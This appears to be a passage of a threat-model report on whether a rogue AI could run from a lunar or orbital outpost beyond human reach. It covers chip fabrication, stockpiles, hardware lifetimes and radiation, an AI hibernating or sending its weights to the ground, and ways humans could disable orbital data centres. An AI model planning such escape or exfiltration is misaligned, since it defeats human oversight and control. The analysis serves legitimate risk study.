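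In *Bootstrapping Neural Electronics from Lunar Resources for In-Situ Artificial Intelligence Applications*, Ellery says that making modern chips from lunar resources would be impossible. He cites the shortage of chemicals on the Moon, the tightly controlled conditions and extreme temperatures that manufacturing requires, the cost of chip factories, and the damage that lunar heat, cold and radiation do to finished chips. The last reason seems weak, since landers have kept chips working on the Moon for years. Cost might also matter less to an AI whose robots built the factory. The manufacturing problems are much harder to dismiss.

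### From rock to wafer

Lunar soil is about a fifth silicon, nearly all of it combined with oxygen. Furnaces on Earth use carbon to remove the oxygen from quartz, which produces silicon that is about 99% pure. Chips need silicon with no more than about one foreign atom in a billion. To reach that purity, chemical plants react the silicon with hydrogen chloride, distil the resulting liquid, and use hydrogen to turn its vapour back into solid silicon at about 1,100°C. Carbon, hydrogen and chlorine are scarce on the Moon. An outpost could recycle most of what it used, but it would have to replace whatever leaked.

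The silicon must then become a single crystal. Manufacturers melt it in a crucible of very pure quartz and slowly pull a crystal out of the melt. The crucible usually cracks as it cools, so they need a steady supply of new ones. Much of the quartz comes from mines around one small town in North Carolina. Another method melts only a narrow band of a silicon rod at a time and needs no crucible. Low gravity might help with this method, because the molten band would sag less. Saws then cut the crystal into thin discs called wafers, and machines polish them almost perfectly flat with a chemical slurry.

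An outpost could skip all this by importing wafers, but it would make more sense to import finished chips, which weigh no more than the wafer they come from. A standard wafer 300 mm across weighs about 128 g and has room for roughly 60 processors the size of the one in an H100.

### Printing the circuits

Lithography is the step that prints a circuit on a wafer. A machine coats the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical called photoresist, then shines light on it in the pattern of one layer of the circuit. A developer washes away part of the photoresist, leaving openings where other machines can add or remove material. An advanced chip goes through this cycle dozens of times, usually with a different mask (a template of the pattern) for each layer.

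Making the H100 requires extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. The lithography machine produces this light by firing a laser at droplets of tin, which reach almost 220,000°C, according to Intel. Air and glass absorb the light, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. Magnets levitate the table that holds the wafer. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machine, says its sensors measure the table's position 20,000 times a second to within 60 picometres, less than the size of a silicon atom.

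ASML is the only company that makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. Its newest model weighs more than 150 tonnes, about four Starship launches' worth of cargo to the Moon. The first one took 250 engineers six months to install, according to the Taipei Times (2024). An earlier model has 100,000 parts, 3,000 cables and more than a mile of hosing, by Intel's count, and the Irish building that houses it took 18 months to prepare. *EUV complexity*, a caption on the trade site Optics.org, gives 457,000 parts and 17 tonnes, apparently for the laser alone, so part counts depend heavily on what the manufacturer counts as a part. ASML's *2025 Annual Report* lists 5,100 suppliers. An outpost with one machine would need either a very large store of spares or the ability to make parts that only a few firms on Earth can make.

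Even in the vacuum of space, the machine would need its own clean vacuum chamber, with a little hydrogen flowing through it to protect the mirrors. Lunar dust would constantly threaten to contaminate the chamber. An outpost would also need fresh supplies of photoresist, a carbon-based chemical that manufacturers purify to a very high standard.

### Layers, doping and packaging

Between rounds of lithography, some machines deposit thin films of metal or insulator from gases, and others etch material away. The *2025 Sustainability Report* of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's processors, mentions carbon tetrafluoride for etching and nitrogen trifluoride for deposition. TSMC treats its exhaust to remove 96% of such gases. An outpost short of fluorine would have to recover them instead and purify them enough to reuse.

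The elements used for doping, which are added in small amounts to control how silicon conducts, are easier to supply. An ion implanter fires atoms of boron, phosphorus or arsenic into the wafer, and a furnace then repairs the damage to the crystal. One gram of phosphorus could give more than 25,000 wafers a heavy dose if none were wasted. Borgue and Hein list phosphorus and arsenic among the semiconductor materials in asteroids, but a small jar from Earth would last for generations. Keeping the implanter working would be harder than supplying these elements.

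Every step also has to be extremely clean, because one speck of dust can ruin a chip. A simple estimate is

share of chips that work = e^(−defects per cm² × chip area in cm²)

At 0.1 fatal defects per square centimetre, 44% of chips as large as the H100's processor would work, but at one defect per square centimetre, only about one in 3,400 would. Designers can reduce the loss by including spare circuits, and an outpost could make much smaller chips, which are less likely to contain a defect.

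After the wafer is tested, packaging machines cut it up and connect each processor to its memory and to a base that carries power and signals. The bases usually contain plastics, so a lunar factory would have to import carbon, find it in polar ice or use ceramics instead. The memory comes from a different kind of factory, so a processor factory alone would not be enough. An H100's memory consists of stacks of thin chips, each with billions of tiny capacitors, and three companies make nearly all memory of this type.

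A typical chip factory, or fab, has about 1,200 advanced tools, according to Intel. If they averaged 5 tonnes each, they would weigh 6,000 tonnes and need 156 Starship launches to reach the Moon. An outpost could manage with one tool of each type, but a hundred tools would still weigh 500 tonnes, five times as much as NASA's whole 1980 seed. Production could also stop if any one of them broke.

Intel's Irish fab was part of a $7 billion construction project (Intel, 2022), and the newest fabs cost more than $20 billion. Fabs also use a lot of power. TSMC's figures imply that it used about 28.8 billion kilowatt-hours in 2025, an average of 3.3 gigawatts across all its sites.

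Water may be less of a problem on a small scale. A large fab can use tens of millions of litres a day, and a common estimate is about 8 tonnes per wafer. At the 5.6% water that NASA found in a polar crater, an outpost would need about 150 tonnes of icy soil to supply the water for one wafer. If it made only a few wafers a week, it could reuse much of the water as long as it could keep purifying it.

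### Bringing a stockpile instead

Few outposts would need to make their own chips if they could bring enough with them. Nvidia's H100 comes as a card weighing about 1.2 kg or in 130 kg servers that hold eight processors. The table uses the same optimistic Starship figures as before and excludes packing materials.

| What the outpost imports | Mass per H100 | Number in one tonne | Number in one launch to low Earth orbit | Number reaching the Moon per launch |
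|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete servers | 16.3 kg | 61 | 9,200 | 2,400 |
| Cards | 1.2 kg | 830 | 125,000 | 32,000 |
| Bare processor and memory chips | About 3 g | 330,000 | 50 million | 13 million |

The bare chips would be useful only to an outpost that could package them, but packaging chips is much easier than making them. Acquiring the chips would be a bigger obstacle than their mass, since 50 million is more accelerators (processors built for AI work) than Nvidia sells in a year. At $25,000 each, a typical price when H100s were new, 32,000 cards would cost $800 million. A rogue AI could hardly make that purchase unnoticed, but a narrow faction that owned data centres might already have the chips.

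If the outpost ran 1,000 cards at a time and replaced them every five years, 32,000 cards would last 160 years. The running cards would draw about 350 kilowatts. A frontier laboratory uses far more cards and power, but this would be enough to run many copies of a capable model. The 160 years is an upper limit, because chips may fail sooner in space or deteriorate in storage. The outpost's chips would also fall further behind those on Earth each year.

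### Making older chips

An outpost could run an AI without the most advanced chips, so it would not need EUV machines. Nvidia's A100, from 2020, does about 55% as much computing per watt as the H100, and TSMC makes it with older machines that use longer-wavelength ultraviolet light.

Google's first AI processor, the TPU of 2015, used an even older 28-nanometre process (the number names a generation of chipmaking). It could perform up to 92 trillion simple operations a second on 75 watts. An H100 doing similar 8-bit arithmetic performs only 2.3 times as many operations per watt. The TPU's memory was a much bigger limitation. A language model with 8 billion weights, stored at one byte each, would nearly fill its 8 gigabytes. The chip could read from memory at 34 gigabytes a second, so reading all the weights once would take about a quarter of a second. It could therefore produce about four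 tokens, or short pieces of text, each second.

As a rough rule, the energy a chip uses per operation grows with the size of its features and the square of its voltage. The table applies this rule to the TPU to estimate figures for coarser chips, assuming they are equally well designed.

| Process | Typical voltage | Energy per operation compared with the H100 | Memory chips needed for 8 billion weights |
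|---|---|---|---|
| 28 nm | 0.9 V | 2.3 times | 15 |
| 180 nm, from about 2000 | 1.8 V | 60 times | 240 |
| 1,000 nm (1 micrometre), from the 1980s | 5 V | 2,500 times | 61,000 |

Even on the 1980s process, the arithmetic for one token would take only about 14 joules, though moving the data between so many chips would take more. The number of chips is the bigger problem, because a model with a trillion weights would need about 30,000 memory chips on the 180 nm process and over 7 million on the coarsest one. A small model could probably handle routine work at an outpost, but it seems a poor choice for repairing unfamiliar machinery without help.

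Older processes also simplify chipmaking less than they appear to. A 180 nm fab does not need EUV lithography, but it still needs very pure silicon, photoresist, etching gases, ion implanters and clean rooms.

### Simpler ways of making them

Japan's minimal-fab programme, led by the national research institute AIST, comes closest to a chip factory that one rocket could carry. Each machine is about 30 cm wide and processes one half-inch wafer at a time. Sealed capsules carry the wafers between machines, so the factory needs no clean room. The lithography machine needs no masks. If a production line had fifty machines weighing 200 kg each, it would weigh 10 tonnes, well within one Starship's cargo to the Moon.

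But the programme is meant for small batches of sensors and simple circuits, with features around a micrometre across. A half-inch wafer would hold only one 1-megabit memory chip of the 1980s type. Making the 61,000 chips for the small language model would take about 14 months at one wafer every ten minutes, even if every chip worked. The machines also need wafers, gases and spare parts from outside suppliers.

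Electron-beam writing can produce far finer features. It draws a pattern directly in the resist with a narrow beam of electrons, so it doesn't need masks or an EUV machine, but it is very slow:

writing time = charge needed per cm² × area to expose ÷ beam current

An electron beam carrying one billionth of an ampere would take almost five days to expose one layer of an H100-sized processor, assuming the resist needs 100 microcoulombs per square centimetre and half the chip's area needs exposure. Sixty layers would take over nine months. Mask makers already use machines with more than 250,000 beams, which could greatly reduce this time, though a patient AI might accept even nine months. However, the beam replaces only lithography, and a mistake in any other step could waste months of writing.

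Ellery's vacuum tubes would need only a few materials, namely tungsten and nickel from meteorites, glass, and some oxides and wiring. His review *Is In Situ Electronics Fabrication Feasible on the Moon?* also finds that making tubes there is feasible but making transistors is not. But tubes are bulky. ENIAC, an early American computer, had almost 17,500 of them, weighed over 25 tonnes and used 150 kilowatts. At about 5,000 additions a second, it would have taken at least 37 days to do the arithmetic for one token from the 8-billion-weight model. For memory, Ellery proposes small magnetic rings that each store one bit. If each ring weighed a milligram, the rings needed to store that model would weigh 64 tonnes.

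Ellery tries to save space by building neural networks directly as circuits instead of simulating them on a general-purpose computer. His first design, a simulation with vacuum-tube components, failed to learn even though its parts worked separately. The second steered a small rover around obstacles, but it used ordinary transistors and had only about a dozen adjustable connections, which had to be set by hand during training. The experiment supports the idea of using simple control circuits on the Moon, but it provides little evidence about whether a language model could run there.

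Chips from a small fab, like vacuum tubes, would be most useful in an outpost's simpler machines, because a processor no better than those of the 1980s can control many pumps, motors and mining robots.

### What companies have made in orbit

Space Forge, a British company, launched a small satellite called ForgeStar-1 in June 2025 to test equipment for growing semiconductor crystals. According to Space Forge's *ForgeStar-1* (2026), the satellite had generated plasma, a hot, electrically charged gas, more than 100 times by March 2026. The European Space Agency (ESA, 2026) says the test confirmed that an automated satellite can create and control the conditions for growing crystals from gas.

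To get from a plasma to a processor, the equipment still has to grow a good crystal, other machines have to turn it into a wafer, and a fab has to build transistors on it and connect them. Space Forge is also working with wide-bandgap semiconductors (Space Forge, 2025), not the silicon used in AI processors. These materials can handle high voltages and temperatures and are used mainly in power and radio equipment. Notebookcheck reports that ForgeStar-1 was not built to bring anything back and that nobody has independently verified the claims about how well the materials will perform. The next satellite is meant to return its crystals to Earth, where existing factories could use them.

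In the 1990s, NASA's Wake Shield Facility, a steel disc carried into orbit by the Space Shuttle, grew thin films of the semiconductor gallium arsenide in the very clean vacuum behind it. But nobody is yet known to have made a working processor in space.

A small factory on Earth would be a convincing sign of progress if it turned imitation lunar soil into working processors and memory for several years, with robots making its spare parts and recycling its chemicals. It would also have to make enough chips to replace those in its own machines and to run the AI in charge. Making a transistor in orbit from imported wafers and gases would be an achievement, but an outpost could not rely on that method if people on Earth stopped deliveries.

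## How long AI computers run in space without repair

An outpost that cannot make chips lasts only as long as the chips it brought and the equipment that powers and cools them. Nobody knows how quickly modern AI processors fail in space, because very few have flown. The best failure figures come from data centres on Earth, where technicians replace the processors that fail.

### Failures on Earth

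Forethought's rate of 9% a year comes from the 16,384 H100s on which Meta trained its Llama 3 model. Forethought describes 419 hardware failures in 54 days, but that number also covers other problems. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta counts 419 unexpected interruptions of every kind and attributes about 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. The total includes 54 software bugs and 35 faults in network switches and cables. Faulty processors caused 148 interruptions, and the memory packaged with them caused another 72. To turn such counts into a yearly rate:

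yearly rate = events ÷ processors × 365 ÷ 54

Counting all 419 events gives a rate of 17%, while counting only the 220 processor and memory faults gives 9.1%. Forethought therefore seems to have used the right events but described them wrongly. Meta's table also lists the 148 processor faults as 30.1% of the total, when they are 35%. If the percentage is right and the count is wrong, the 9.1% rate drops to about 8%.

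The rate of permanent failures may be below even 8% or 9%. Some of the processors that stopped the training run probably worked again after a restart, and Meta's figures don't separate them from the ones that technicians had to replace. However, Breakthrough Journal's *Data Centers Won't Be In Space Anytime Soon* puts the useful life of a chip under heavy training loads at two to three years, which would mean losing about a third of the chips each year. Meta's data show a lower failure rate than that, although they cover less than two months. An outpost could also run its chips below full power to keep them cooler.

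*Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (2025) analyzes two and a half years of errors from Delta, an American supercomputer that uses three models of Nvidia processor. Memory was the second-largest cause of interruptions at Meta, but Delta's memory went more than 30 times as long between errors as the rest of the processor hardware. The study projects that larger systems would need 5% to 20% more processors to cover failures, even though they have technicians.

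Without technicians, the losses add up:

processors left = starting number × (1 − yearly loss)^years

| Yearly loss | Left after 5 years | Left after 20 years | Half left after | A tenth left after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 86% | 54% | 23 years | 76 years |
| 9% | 62% | 15% | 7.3 years | 24 years |
| 17% | 39% | 2% | 3.7 years | 12 years |

The 3% row illustrates what gentle use might achieve. The later columns assume the failure rate stays constant, which it probably wouldn't. In *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers*, Turyshev (2026) adds together a steady background rate, early failures that fade as faulty parts drop out, and wear-out that grows with age. Launch vibration can add to the early failures by weakening solder and connectors. SpaceX (2026) releases new Starlink satellites at low altitude and checks them there before raising their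 orbits, which limits how long a faulty one stays in space.

Meta's 54 days cover only the start of this curve. They may include an unusual number of early failures, which would make 9% too pessimistic for the next few years, but they are too short to show wear-out. If the annual failure rate stayed at 9% for eight years and then rose by 5 percentage points every year, only 4% of the processors would still work after 15 years, compared with 24% at a constant rate. After 20 years, fewer than 1% would still work.

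### Spares and backups

An outpost could make its processors last longer by leaving some switched off. Suppose it needs 1,000 and brings 3,000. If it runs them all from the start and loses 9% a year, it will be down to 1,000 in less than 12 years. If it instead runs 1,000 and turns on a spare whenever one fails, the spares last about 21 years. This assumes that idle chips don't deteriorate, which is optimistic because radiation reaches them too. Each spare also needs its own connections to power and cooling, unless a robot can move it into place.

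Breakthrough Journal argues that an orbital data centre would need to run three identical systems in parallel, so that two could outvote one that made a mistake. This would triple the equipment needed for the same work. It is also a poor way to make an outpost last. If each system survives with probability R, the chance that at least two of the three survive is

3R² − 2R³

If each processor has a 9% chance of failing each year, a group of three has a 68% chance of still having two working processors or more after five years, while a single processor has a 62% chance of still working. After 20 years, the chance is only 6% for the group, compared with 15% for the single processor. An outpost would do better to repeat important calculations on whichever processors still worked.

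Large models have a similar problem because they run on several processors at once. Only about 2% of eight-processor servers would have all eight working after five years, so software would have to form new groups from the processors that still worked. Extra processors would not help much if one faulty software update or a leak in a shared cooling loop disabled them all.

### Radiation

Radiation gradually builds up electric charge in a chip's insulating layers until its transistors leak current or stop switching properly. Engineers measure the accumulated radiation dose in rad, or in krad (thousands of rad). A single particle can also change a stored 0 to a 1. This error, called a bit flip, does no lasting damage. In latch-up, which is more serious, a particle opens a path for current that can burn out the chip unless a protective circuit cuts the power quickly.

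Engineers can design chips to resist radiation, but *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) rules them out for affordable AI computing in orbit because they are expensive, slower and several generations behind. An outpost might use them to control its power and cooling, but it would probably have to run its AI on ordinary processors.

Google has carried out the most relevant radiation test of an AI processor, described in *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025). The researchers put Google's Trillium chip in a beam of protons with an energy of 67 million electronvolts. They ran the chip at full power while testing its memory and arithmetic and running a language-type model on it. Its memory began to show irregularities after a dose of 2 krad. Everything else kept working up to 15 krad,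 the highest dose they gave a single chip, and the radiation caused no permanent failures.

The expected dose in orbit behind 10 mm of aluminium is 150 rad a year, or 750 rad over a five-year mission. In testing, the memory tolerated almost three times that five-year dose, and the rest of the chip tolerated at least 20 times. But the test beam could deliver 1 krad a minute, enough to give a chip a century's orbital dose in 15 minutes, and the slower exposure in orbit can affect chips differently.

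Errors were much more common than damage. The model produced a wrong result with no warning roughly once every 17 rad, or about nine times per chip per year in orbit. An outpost with 1,000 chips would have about one such error an hour. Most would do little harm, but a wrong instruction to a robot could break something. Memory errors too large for the chip to correct occurred about once every 44 rad, or three to four times a year. That is well above Forethought's estimate of 0.01 to 0.1 a year for an H100-class processor, and the difference between the two chips may not explain the whole gap.

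These errors look manageable for an AI that only runs a finished model. Its weights don't change, so it can reload them from a clean copy. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) recommends combining safeguards such as error-correcting memory, repeating critical calculations, saved checkpoints and output checks. Training a new model would be riskier because an unnoticed error could spread through the weights.

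Breakthrough Journal objects that Google used protons of only one energy, while satellites meet many kinds of radiation. The objection is only partly right, because the protons passed through a heatsink and a circuit board and so reached the chip with a range of energies. But the beam contained no heavy ions, which are the nuclei of heavier atoms such as iron. Heavy ions make up a small part of the cosmic rays that reach the Solar System from elsewhere in the galaxy, but they are much more likely than protons to cause latch-up.

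NASA's tests of Nvidia processors give limited evidence of how long AI computers would last in space. *Proton Testing of nVidia GTX 1050 GPU* (Wyrwas, 2017) describes an April 2017 test that exposed a consumer graphics card to 200-million-electronvolt protons. *Proton Testing of nVidia Jetson TX1*, also by Wyrwas, describes an October 2016 test of a small computer for robots and other devices. Both tests looked for errors caused by single particles, not for gradual damage. According to Forethought, NASA exposed Nvidia processors to 6 krad of radiation without a permanent failure. But *Guidance on Standardizing GPU Test Approaches*, by Wyrwas, LaBel and colleagues, lists the graphics card's memory as 2 gigabytes, while an H100 has 80.

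NASA has tested a newer AI chip, EdgeCortix's SAKURA-II, with heavy ions. *NASA Testing Confirms EdgeCortix SAKURA-II Radiation Resilience* (Cox, 2026) reports the company's claim that the results make the chip suitable for the Moon. It is a small chip for cameras, robots and similar equipment, so the result is encouraging for an outpost's simpler machines but is little evidence of how well a data-centre processor would withstand radiation.

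### Dose in different places

In low Earth orbit, a computer's radiation dose depends on altitude more than anything else. Earth's magnetic field traps protons in a belt that peaks at 3,000 to 4,000 km, and Forethought estimates that the number of these protons rises about tenfold for every 300 km a satellite climbs towards that peak. The table uses Forethought's doses behind 10 mm of aluminium.

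| Altitude | Dose per year | Time to reach 2 krad | Time to reach 15 krad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 km | About 50 rad | 40 years | 300 years |
| 550 km | About 150 rad | 13 years | 100 years |
| 800 km | 1,000 to 2,000 rad | 1 to 2 years | 7.5 to 15 years |

Forethought assigns Google's 150 rad to 550 km, but Google's example cluster would fly at 650 km, so the figures could be off by a factor of two. They still suggest that an outpost at 550 km would fail for some other reason before the accumulated radiation dose disabled it. Starmind's planned orbits reach about 1,000 km, and Forethought expects chips at 800 to 1,000 km to degrade within a year or two even with this shielding. More aluminium would help and is fairly cheap. At $500 per kilogram, launching a 20 mm thick shell would cost about $200,000 for a satellite carrying $9 million of chips.

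The Moon and deep space lie outside the belts, so the usual dose there is lower than at 550 km. When the Sun was quiet, China's Chang'e 4 lander on the far side of the Moon and NASA's Curiosity rover on its flight to Mars measured roughly 10 to 20 rad a year. But Earth's magnetic field doesn't keep out heavy ions there, and a major solar storm could add hundreds of rad in a few days. An outpost on the Moon or an asteroid could bury its computers under a few metres of soil or rock, leaving only the solar panels and radiators exposed.

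An AI computer's chips could take more radiation damage on the way to their destination than after they arrive. A chemical rocket crosses the Van Allen radiation belts in hours, but a craft with electric thrusters spirals through them for weeks or months, which could use up much of the chips' radiation tolerance.

### Cooling

Nearly all the electricity that a computer uses turns into heat, and in a vacuum that heat can leave only as infrared radiation. The Stefan-Boltzmann law gives the amount. A flat panel that radiates from both sides gets rid of

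net heat per m² = 2 × emissivity × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × temperature⁴ − heat absorbed per m²

where the temperature is in kelvin (degrees above absolute zero). Emissivity measures how well a surface radiates compared with a perfect emitter. Forethought uses 0.92, for a white paint. At 20°C, or 293 K, the panel emits 770 watts per square metre and absorbs 137 from the Sun and Earth, leaving 633. To cool 1 MW of equipment, an outpost therefore needs

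1,000,000 ÷ 633 ≈ 1,580 m²

or a square about 40 metres on each side. At Forethought's 3.6 kg per square metre, including pipes and pumps, this radiator would weigh 5.7 tonnes. The 1,000 cards in the earlier stockpile example would need about 550 m². Running the panels at 40°C instead would cut the area by more than a quarter, but the chips would also be hotter, and heat shortens their lives.

Turyshev estimates that 1 MW of computing needs about 2,500 m² of radiators. This includes another quarter of a megawatt for power conversion, pumps and other equipment, and allows for less favourable conditions. The 2.15 million square feet (about 200,000 m²) of radiators that Tokos cites for one orbital data centre would cool about 126 MW at 633 watts per square metre. The main uncertainty is whether such light panels would work, because nobody has flown them at this scale. Radiators like those on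 the International Space Station would weigh about 77 tonnes for the same 1 MW.

Cooling also has to work without interruption. Turyshev calculates that a 5 kW computer module weighing 25 kg would warm by 0.4°C a second if its coolant stopped flowing, using up a 25°C safety margin in about a minute. The outpost would need automatic switches to cut the power within seconds, and separate cooling loops so that one leak didn't stop all the cooling.

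At most sites on the Moon, the ground gets hotter than 100°C at midday, and a radiator facing it absorbs some of that heat. Near the poles, the ground stays much cooler and the Sun shines for more of the year, which makes both cooling and power easier.

### Other parts that wear out

Some solar panels last much longer than others. Starlink uses cheap silicon cells, which Forethought assumes lose 8% of their output a year. They would produce 66% of their original power after five years and 19% after 20. Cells made for spacecraft lose about 0.18% a year on the Chinese satellite Gaofen-3. At that rate, they would still produce 96% after 20 years.

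Special solar cells cost $50 to $100 per watt, compared with $0.20 to $0.50 for silicon, so companies have little reason to buy them for satellites they plan to replace after five years. Someone building a refuge might pay the extra $50 million to $100 million per megawatt. But silicon panels might be good enough if 9% of the processors failed each year, since the power supply and the number of working processors would then decline at about the same rate.

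Satellites point themselves with reaction wheels, which are heavy discs spun by motors. Problems with pointing cause about a fifth of spacecraft failures, though some wheels on the Hubble Space Telescope lasted about 15 years. Batteries wear out as they charge and discharge, which would happen about 30,000 times in five years if the satellite passed through Earth's shadow on every orbit. A satellite in nearly constant sunlight avoids most of these cycles.

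Thrusters could set a firmer limit, because satellites in low Earth orbit need them to counter drag from the thin air. Starlink's thrusters are meant to last five years. At 550 km, a satellite that can no longer raise its orbit usually burns up within about five years. At 800 km, it could stay up for a century or more, but it would receive at least seven times as much radiation. An outpost on the Moon would need neither thrusters nor reaction wheels once it had landed.

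Debris seems to be less of a threat than its reputation suggests. Forethought reports no confirmed loss of a Starlink satellite to a debris strike in about 27,000 satellite-years, although a data centre's large radiators would be easier to hit. Solar storms are a rarer danger. In February 2022, a moderate storm expanded the upper atmosphere and brought down 38 of 49 newly launched Starlink satellites, which were at an altitude of only 210 km. The biggest storms, which may come once every 150 to 500 years, could cause bursts of errors and damage solar panels on many satellites at once.

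Failures also combine. *Orbital Data Centers* puts the cost of losing entire satellites in one formula:

cost multiplier = λT ÷ (1 − e^(−λT))

where λ is the yearly rate of loss and T is the mission length. With *Orbital Data Centers* (2026)'s example of 10% a year for five years, computing costs 1.27 times as much as it would if no satellites failed, and at 20% it costs 1.58 times as much. A company can treat these losses as an expense and launch replacements, but an outpost without supplies just shrinks.

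### What has worked in space so far

Starcloud-1's H100 has the most direct record, but it is short. The satellite launched on 2 November 2025. Its main aim, according to Data Center Frontier's *Starcloud Launches Orbital AI Data Center With NVIDIA H100 GPU*, was to find out whether a high-power processor can work reliably in space. Starcloud says that in December it ran a version of Google's Gemini model and trained nanoGPT, a very small language model. SatNOGS's satellite database entry, *STARCLOUD-1*, still listed the satellite as operational in May 2026.

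A satellite can keep operating after its processor has failed. Even if the H100 was still working, that would not show that its failure rate is low, because a chip with a 9% yearly failure rate would last that long 95% of the time, and a chip with a 50% rate would do so 68% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 9%, engineers would need about 32 chip-years without a failure. The five data-centre chips that American companies have in orbit would take more than six years to accumulate that.

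China's Three-Body constellation has had 12 satellites in orbit since May 2025 and could produce better evidence sooner. However, running a language model on the satellites tests how well their computers perform rather than how long they last.

Ordinary servers have worked on the International Space Station for longer. Hewlett Packard Enterprise's first Spaceborne Computer launched in 2017 and returned to Earth in 2019 after more than a year of use, although several of its solid-state drives had failed. The station is a mild environment for a computer because it flies at about 400 km and has air, water cooling and astronauts who can replace parts.

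The computers that have run longest in space are much simpler than those used for AI. NASA's two Voyager probes left Earth in 1977 and were still sending back data in 2025. Each has about 70 kilobytes of computer memory, less than a millionth of an H100's. Their transistors are also much larger than modern ones, so a single particle of radiation is less likely to disrupt them. When a memory chip on Voyager 1 failed in 2023, engineers on Earth took about five months to find the problem and move the affected software elsewhere in memory. An AI on board might be able to do this kind of repair itself if enough of its hardware still worked.

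The Voyager probes show that electronics can survive for decades in space, but they are weak evidence about AI processors, which pack billions of tiny transistors together and run hot.

### Robots that repair

Astronauts repaired Hubble five times between 1993 and 2009. Robots have done much less. On the International Space Station, people on the ground control a two-armed robot called Dextre to replace batteries and other boxes that engineers designed for easy removal. Northrop Grumman's servicing spacecraft docked with ageing communications satellites in 2020 and 2021 and took over their steering, but did not open them. The company planned to launch a successor with robotic arms in 2026. Replacing failed processors inside a data centre for years without human help would be far beyond anything these machines have done.

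Turyshev estimates the work such a repair service would do for a 1 MW data centre in orbit. His design has ten active sections and one in reserve, with the computers divided into 200 modules that a robot can replace. He assumes that 12% of the modules fail each year. Together with failures in pumps, storage, power equipment and robots, that makes about 70 repairs a year. Planned replacements add more than 320 jobs, and the robots would work 560 to 700 hours a year. These numbers are design assumptions and have not been measured on a working system.

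Many of the planned jobs replace working computers with newer ones, which an outpost cut off from Earth couldn't do. Without the upgrades to computers, storage and networking, the data centre would need 2.6 to 4.4 tonnes of replacement parts a year, by Turyshev's figures. That excludes fuel, packaging and the loss of whole sections. A 20-year supply would weigh 52 to 88 tonnes, about as much as the data centre itself.

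The robots would break too. Turyshev assumes that 10% of their major units fail each year, a higher rate than for most of the equipment they repair. Robots could fix one another, and if each of four worked 95% of the time, at least two would be working 99.95% of the time. But one software fault or a broken rail could stop all four.

He expects robots to handle standard parts but still wants astronauts or a visiting repair craft as a last resort for stuck connectors, unknown leaks and damaged wiring. His target is for no more than one job in 1,000 to need outside help. Excluding upgrades, an outpost would have about 140 jobs a year, so at that rate it would need outside help about once every seven years. A capable AI might solve many of these problems by trying different tools and sacrificing less important equipment. But it would have no astronauts to call, so it could lose a whole section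 to one bad leak.

### How long an unattended outpost could run

A commercial data centre in low Earth orbit would probably stay useful for about five years after people abandoned it, and perhaps ten if its thrusters and cooling kept working. A purpose-built outpost on the Moon, with buried computers, long-lasting solar cells and spare processors already connected, could plausibly run for 10 to 20 years without repair. If it started with 1 MW of computing and lost 9% of its processors and 3% of its separate sections each year, about 8% of its computing would remain after 20 years, or roughly 240 H100 cards, which is still enough to run a large model. If wear-out began after eight years, as in the earlier example, probably one card or none would remain.

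Capable repair robots and enough spare parts might extend this lifetime to several decades, but no hardware flown so far supports a confident estimate. An AI willing to wait could also switch off nearly all its processors and occasionally turn a few on to check whether conditions on Earth had changed. This would reduce heat and electrical wear on the chips, leaving radiation and the ageing of the power system as the main limits. But the AI could not respond to an attack or repair anything that broke until it turned the processors back on.

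## Whether humans could disable AI computers in Earth orbit

Forethought judges that orbital data centres would be harder to steal from than those on the ground, but easier to destroy. That judgement makes sense for a company worried about foreign spies and missiles. The owner could launch the satellites without the AI's weights, send the weights up over an encrypted link, and design the system so that they never have to come back down.

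But a rogue AI would already be on board, and it might want to send its weights to the ground. A link carrying 10 gigabits per second could send a trillion one-byte weights in about 13 minutes. Destroying one satellite is also much easier than destroying a fleet. Forethought thinks the defender of a whole constellation probably has the advantage, because close-range attackers must pursue satellites one at a time while the owner launches replacements in batches.

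The table lists what people could do, from the mildest measure to the most severe.

| Measure | Reach | Record so far | Harm to others | Who could do it in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing resupply | Any Earth orbit | No known use against a whole fleet | Customers gradually lose service | States with launch sites, mainly the United States and China |
| Cutting ground links | Any Earth orbit | Hackers and operators have cut off users on the ground | Customers lose service at once | Operators, and states with ground stations on their territory |
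| Jamming | Any Earth orbit, but often only near the jammer | Common in war | Other radio users nearby lose signals | Most military powers |
| Close-approach spacecraft | Low and geostationary orbits | China towed one of its own dead satellites | Little, if nothing breaks | The United States, China and Russia |
| Directed energy | Mainly low orbits | No publicly confirmed destruction of a satellite | Little or no debris | China and Russia have lasers that can blind sensors |
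| Missiles | About 865 km in tests; perhaps 2,000 km | Four countries have destroyed their own satellites | Debris for months to centuries | The United States, Russia, China and India |
| Nuclear explosion | Most or all of low Earth orbit | Tests that ended in the 1960s | Nearly everyone's satellites there | Nuclear powers with suitable missiles |

### Waiting for the satellites to fall

The simplest measure is to stop launching replacements. The United States made 145 of the world's 259 attempts to reach orbit in one recent year, twice as many as China, according to *Maintaining the Space Edge*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. An embargo would therefore need the cooperation of only a few governments, but it could fail if one major launching country refused to join. The U.S. Space Force's *Space Threat Fact Sheet* reports that China made 37 launches in the first half of 2026 and was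 aiming for 140 by the end of the year.

In low orbits, people could also let the atmosphere do the work. Once a satellite has no propellant left to counter drag from the thin air, it sinks into thicker air, which slows it more. It loses height at a rate proportional to

air density × area facing forward ÷ mass

The air at 800 km is a few hundred times thinner than at 400 km, so a modest increase in altitude lets a satellite stay in orbit much longer.

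| Altitude | Typical time to fall without propellant |
|---|---|
| 160 km | About a day or less |
| 210 km | Days to weeks |
| 400 km | 1 to 2 years |
| 550 km | About 5 years |
| 800 km | A century or more |
| Above 1,000 km | 1,000 years or more |
| 35,786 km (geostationary) | Drag is negligible |

The longer times agree with NASA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, which gives several years for debris below 600 km and often centuries at 800 km. The lowest row reflects SIDC's *What floats around, comes around*, which gives about 160 km as the height below which a satellite can no longer recover. All these times depend on the satellite's shape and on solar activity, which makes the upper atmosphere expand. A European Space Agency engineer quoted in Universe Today gives a time of up to 25 years even below 500 km.

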